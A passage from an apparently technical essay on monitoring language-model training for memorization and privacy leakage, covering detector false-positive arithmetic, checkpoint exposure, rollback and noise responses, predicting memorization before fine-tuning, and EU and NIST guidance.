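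For the same reason, a monitor has to test one group's records when another group's data arrives. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) compared passages that a fine-tuned model had memorized with others that were equally easy for it to learn. Among quickly learned passages from web pages about mathematics, short phrases from a typical memorized passage occurred about 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for a typical passage that the model didn't memorize. This is a correlation, but the email address experiments in *Privacy Ripple Effects* showed that removing overlapping text can stop an address from becoming extractable. A monitor could therefore count the phrases that new data shares with existing records and test the records with the most overlap first.

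### A new observer

A monitor would have to detect when someone new gets access to a checkpoint, because this changes the privacy risk even if the model stays the same. A privacy bound that covers every training step already accounts for the new observer, but an estimate of leakage from the final model alone doesn't apply to anyone who also has an earlier checkpoint.

Testing the two versions separately doesn't establish what they reveal together. Cebere and colleagues audited the checkpoints of several image classifiers one at a time and warn against reading the results as an analysis of releasing several checkpoints. The monitor therefore needs advance notice of a planned release, and must test the new version together with everything the recipient already has.

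### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model trains on 1,000,000 records, of which 1,000 are at risk. A detector catches 80% of those, with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 800 records that are at risk and 9,990 that aren't. Only about 7% of the 10,790 flags are correct, and the detector misses 200 at-risk records.

Real detectors can do worse. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith ranked a million passages by the risk that a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorize them, then compared the top 1% with what the model actually memorized.

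| | Records flagged | Share of at-risk records caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10,790 | 80% | 7% |
| Web text | 10,000 | 94.6% | 0.9% |
| Computer code | 10,000 | 32.8% | 46% |

The detector found nearly all the memorized web text, but the model had memorized so little of it that more than 99% of the flags were wrong. The model memorized far more of the code, so nearly half the flags there were right, even though the detector missed two thirds of the memorized passages. Chen and colleagues don't report how many safe records their early-warning method flags, so a developer can't calculate what share of its flags would be wrong.

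A rule that stops training whenever the detector flags a record would stop every run, since a 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 flags per million records even when nobody is at risk. Waiting for an unusually large number of flags isn't much safer, because a detector whose real false positive rate was 1.08% instead of 1% would produce about 10,800 flags with nobody at risk.

A better automatic action is to run a second test. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 640 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones would remain, so about 86% of the flags would be correct. The number of missed records would rise from 200 to 360. Two scores based on the same loss history tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test should use other evidence, such as shadow models or an attempt to extract the text.

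Deleting all 10,790 records would remove about 1% of the data, which may be acceptable for web text. In hospital data, the falsely flagged records would probably belong to unusual patients, and deleting their notes could remove much of what the model might learn about a rare disease.

Stopping training automatically is more reasonable when the measured noise doesn't match the level used in the privacy accounting. There is only one program to check, and chance can't explain noise at half the intended level.

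### Which responses undo exposure

Biderman and colleagues argue in *Position* that studying training as it happens lets developers intervene, for example by changing the data before memorization takes hold. Intervening cannot change a checkpoint that somebody already has. Whether it reduces what leaks to people who see only the final model depends on how the developers intervene.

Stopping the run prevents further leakage but doesn't reverse what has already leaked. A developer who stopped fine-tuning GPT-2-XL after one pass would still have a model on which the attack identified more than half the members at a 1% false positive rate. Peng and colleagues point out that stopping earlier also makes a robot model worse at its tasks.

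Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint undoes only the exposure that arose after that checkpoint. If the record was in the first batch, the developer may have to go back to the start. Unless training then changes, the same exposure is likely to build up again. With DP-SGD, the developer should still count the discarded steps toward the privacy budget, because their results influenced the decision to go back.

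Dropping a record partway through training stops it from contributing to later updates, but its earlier contributions stay in the parameters. Further training may hide them from an ordinary attacker without erasing them. Retraining from scratch without the record removes its influence from the new model, though it may expose other people's records.

Adding noise reduces what each later step reveals and can blur older traces in the final model. In the one-parameter model without contraction, if a record took part only in the first of 100 steps, another 100 steps at the same noise level would halve the squared signal-to-noise ratio in the final parameter. Doubling the noise's standard deviation for the extra steps would cut the ratio to a fifth of its original value. But the total leakage to someone who saw every update would not fall, and it would already be infinite if the first steps had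 no noise. For deep networks, no theorem guarantees that the blurring will be useful.

Changing the optimizer or its settings is the least predictable response. Lowering the learning rate makes each new update smaller, but it also preserves older traces because later updates mask them less. The evidence on sharpness-aware minimization conflicts, and the stronger study found more leakage. Training fewer parameters may help more. In the image tests by Cebere and colleagues, a model that trained only its last layer showed little leakage, with a final lower bound on μ below 0.09, though a low lower bound is only weak evidence of safety.

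Any automatic response to a warning can itself leak information about a record. If the program stops when the loss on a patient's record looks suspicious, the length of the run depends on that record, and the privacy accounting doesn't include this dependence. An improvised rule like this has no proof covering the decision to stop. Feldman and Zrnic's individual privacy filter avoids the problem because their proof covers the decision to drop a record.

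### Protecting the monitor's own records

A monitor that scores every training record creates a list of everyone in the training data. If that data came from an HIV clinic, someone who stole the list could identify the clinic's patients without a membership attack. The scores would also show which patients had unusual records.

Saved checkpoints help attackers too. Rita and colleagues found that early checkpoints were the most useful references for attacking the finished model, and that checkpoints saved later in training were less useful. An early checkpoint may therefore need as much protection as the final weights, even if it performs too badly to be worth stealing. The log of which records were in which batch is also sensitive, because an attacker who knows the right batch has less to search and raises fewer false alarms.

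The NIST draft warns that a differential-privacy guarantee depends on its assumptions about whom to trust, and that failures of access control can make it meaningless. Even a DP-SGD bound that covers every training step doesn't cover a stolen file of raw scores, because the program computed those scores from the records without adding noise.

The developer should therefore protect these files at least as well as the training data, and keep fewer of them. A program can update each record's running total without saving every gradient length, and can discard the details once the developer has investigated the flagged records. But the developer can't roll back to a deleted checkpoint or test it after a leak.

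### When only the final model leaves the developer

If a developer releases only the final model, a final audit is largely enough to assess exposure, because it tests the model that outsiders will have. If nobody else ever sees the checkpoints, a text that was extractable halfway through training but isn't at the end poses no threat from those checkpoints. Such a developer should put most of the effort into the final audit.

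But that audit works better with losses saved during training. Pollock and colleagues found that the spread of a record's loss over the run identifies vulnerable records far better than its final loss does. A developer who hasn't saved the losses can't use this shortcut afterwards.

A final audit is also a poor check on the training software. Even with access to every update, the 2023 audit missed all three errors that Agrawal and colleagues planted. An auditor with only the final model would usually find less. Measuring the noise, the number of steps and the sampling rate during training would have exposed the errors directly.

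The argument also assumes that the release plan won't change, but a thief may copy a checkpoint, or the developer may later release a second version. A developer who kept no record of the training run would then have little basis for working out what the new observer could learn.

### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

A different objection is that developers could predict the risk before training and remove the dangerous records. The November 2026 study by Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith is good evidence that this is partly possible. Earlier methods for fine-tuning had to train the target model at least partly before making a prediction. The new one works as follows:

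1. Fine-tune a model once on a million short passages, and record which ones it memorizes. A passage counts if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly.
2. Go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning. For each passage, measure how compressible the text is, how well the model already predicts it, and how much one gradient step on the passage lowers its loss.
3. Train a classifier to predict memorization from these measurements.
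4. Use the classifier to rank new data before fine-tuning on it.

The researchers excluded passages that the original model could already recite. For the Pythia model, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.90 on chatbot conversations to 0.999 on books. Much of this performance comes from how well the original model predicted each passage. Ranking web text by that measure alone put 89.1% of the memorized passages in the top 1%, compared with 94.6% for the full classifier. The classifier helped much more on mathematics pages, raising the figure from 39.1% to 73.5%.

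They then removed the highest-ranked passages and fine-tuned another model, Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of passages it memorized.

| Fine-tuning data | All data | Random 10% removed | Highest-risk 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87 | 4.54 | 2.90 |
| Computer code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 1.87 |
| Mathematics pages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Books | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0 |
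| Web text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 |

Removing the highest-risk text had little effect on the model's usefulness, changing its accuracy on five standard tests by at most 1.7 percentage points. Some of the fall in memorization is automatic, because the model can't learn a passage from fine-tuning data that no longer contains it. The totals also don't show whether removal made the model memorize other passages instead, except on books and web text, where no memorization remained.

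The predictions transfer well between most kinds of text. For Pythia, a classifier trained on one kind had an AUC of at least 0.907 on every other kind except chatbot conversations, where it fell to between 0.765 and 0.849. Across model families, the average AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.964 within a family.

A classifier's predictions transfer less reliably to larger models. When a classifier based on a model with 0.5 billion parameters was used to predict what a 14-billion-parameter model would memorize, its AUC was 0.965 on web text but only 0.734 on conversations. The larger model memorized nearly everything the smaller one did, plus many other passages. A trial on a small model can therefore miss some of what a large one will memorize.

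The method also works when near-copies count as memorized, with an AUC of 0.960 on computer code and 0.931 on conversations. But it predicts only whether a model will reproduce a text, which is more likely when the text is easy to learn and full of repeated phrases. Some of the memorized mathematics pages, for example, contained advertising for a test-preparation club. In the image experiments, by contrast, the records most exposed to membership inference were often hard to learn. A note about a rare disease could therefore be ranked low by this method and still be easy to identify as part of the training data.

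Prediction also can't reveal problems that arise during the run, such as a fault in the noise or a stolen checkpoint. Whether a text becomes extractable can depend on which data comes later, as it did for the email addresses in *Privacy Ripple Effects*. The ranking is useful for removing unneeded text and choosing which records to watch, but the run is still worth monitoring.

### What official guidance asks for

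The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how EU data protection authorities should judge a claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, which would put the model outside EU data protection law. The chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data, which an average over all records can't establish.

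Under the opinion, authorities should examine both the training process and the finished model. They should look at how the developer selected and prepared the data, and whether training used methods such as differential privacy. They should check that the developer built the model as planned, for instance through reports of code reviews, and consider how often and how well the developer tested it. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. The documentation should describe protective measures at every stage of the model's life, and a developer who can't show that these measures were effective may breach the duty to demonstrate compliance.

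The list of evidence is optional and open-ended, so a developer could offer tests of intermediate checkpoints and a running total of privacy loss, although neither is specifically listed. Summaries and a description of the method would usually be safer to share than scores for named patients.

NIST's guidance is narrower because it concerns systems that claim differential privacy. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), describes common hazards in implementing it. The 2023 draft says that a future standard should include audits of the implementation and experiments that check how much privacy the system provides. Those checks would cover faults in noise or sampling. The guidance offers much less to a hospital that trains without noise and therefore has no guarantee to evaluate.
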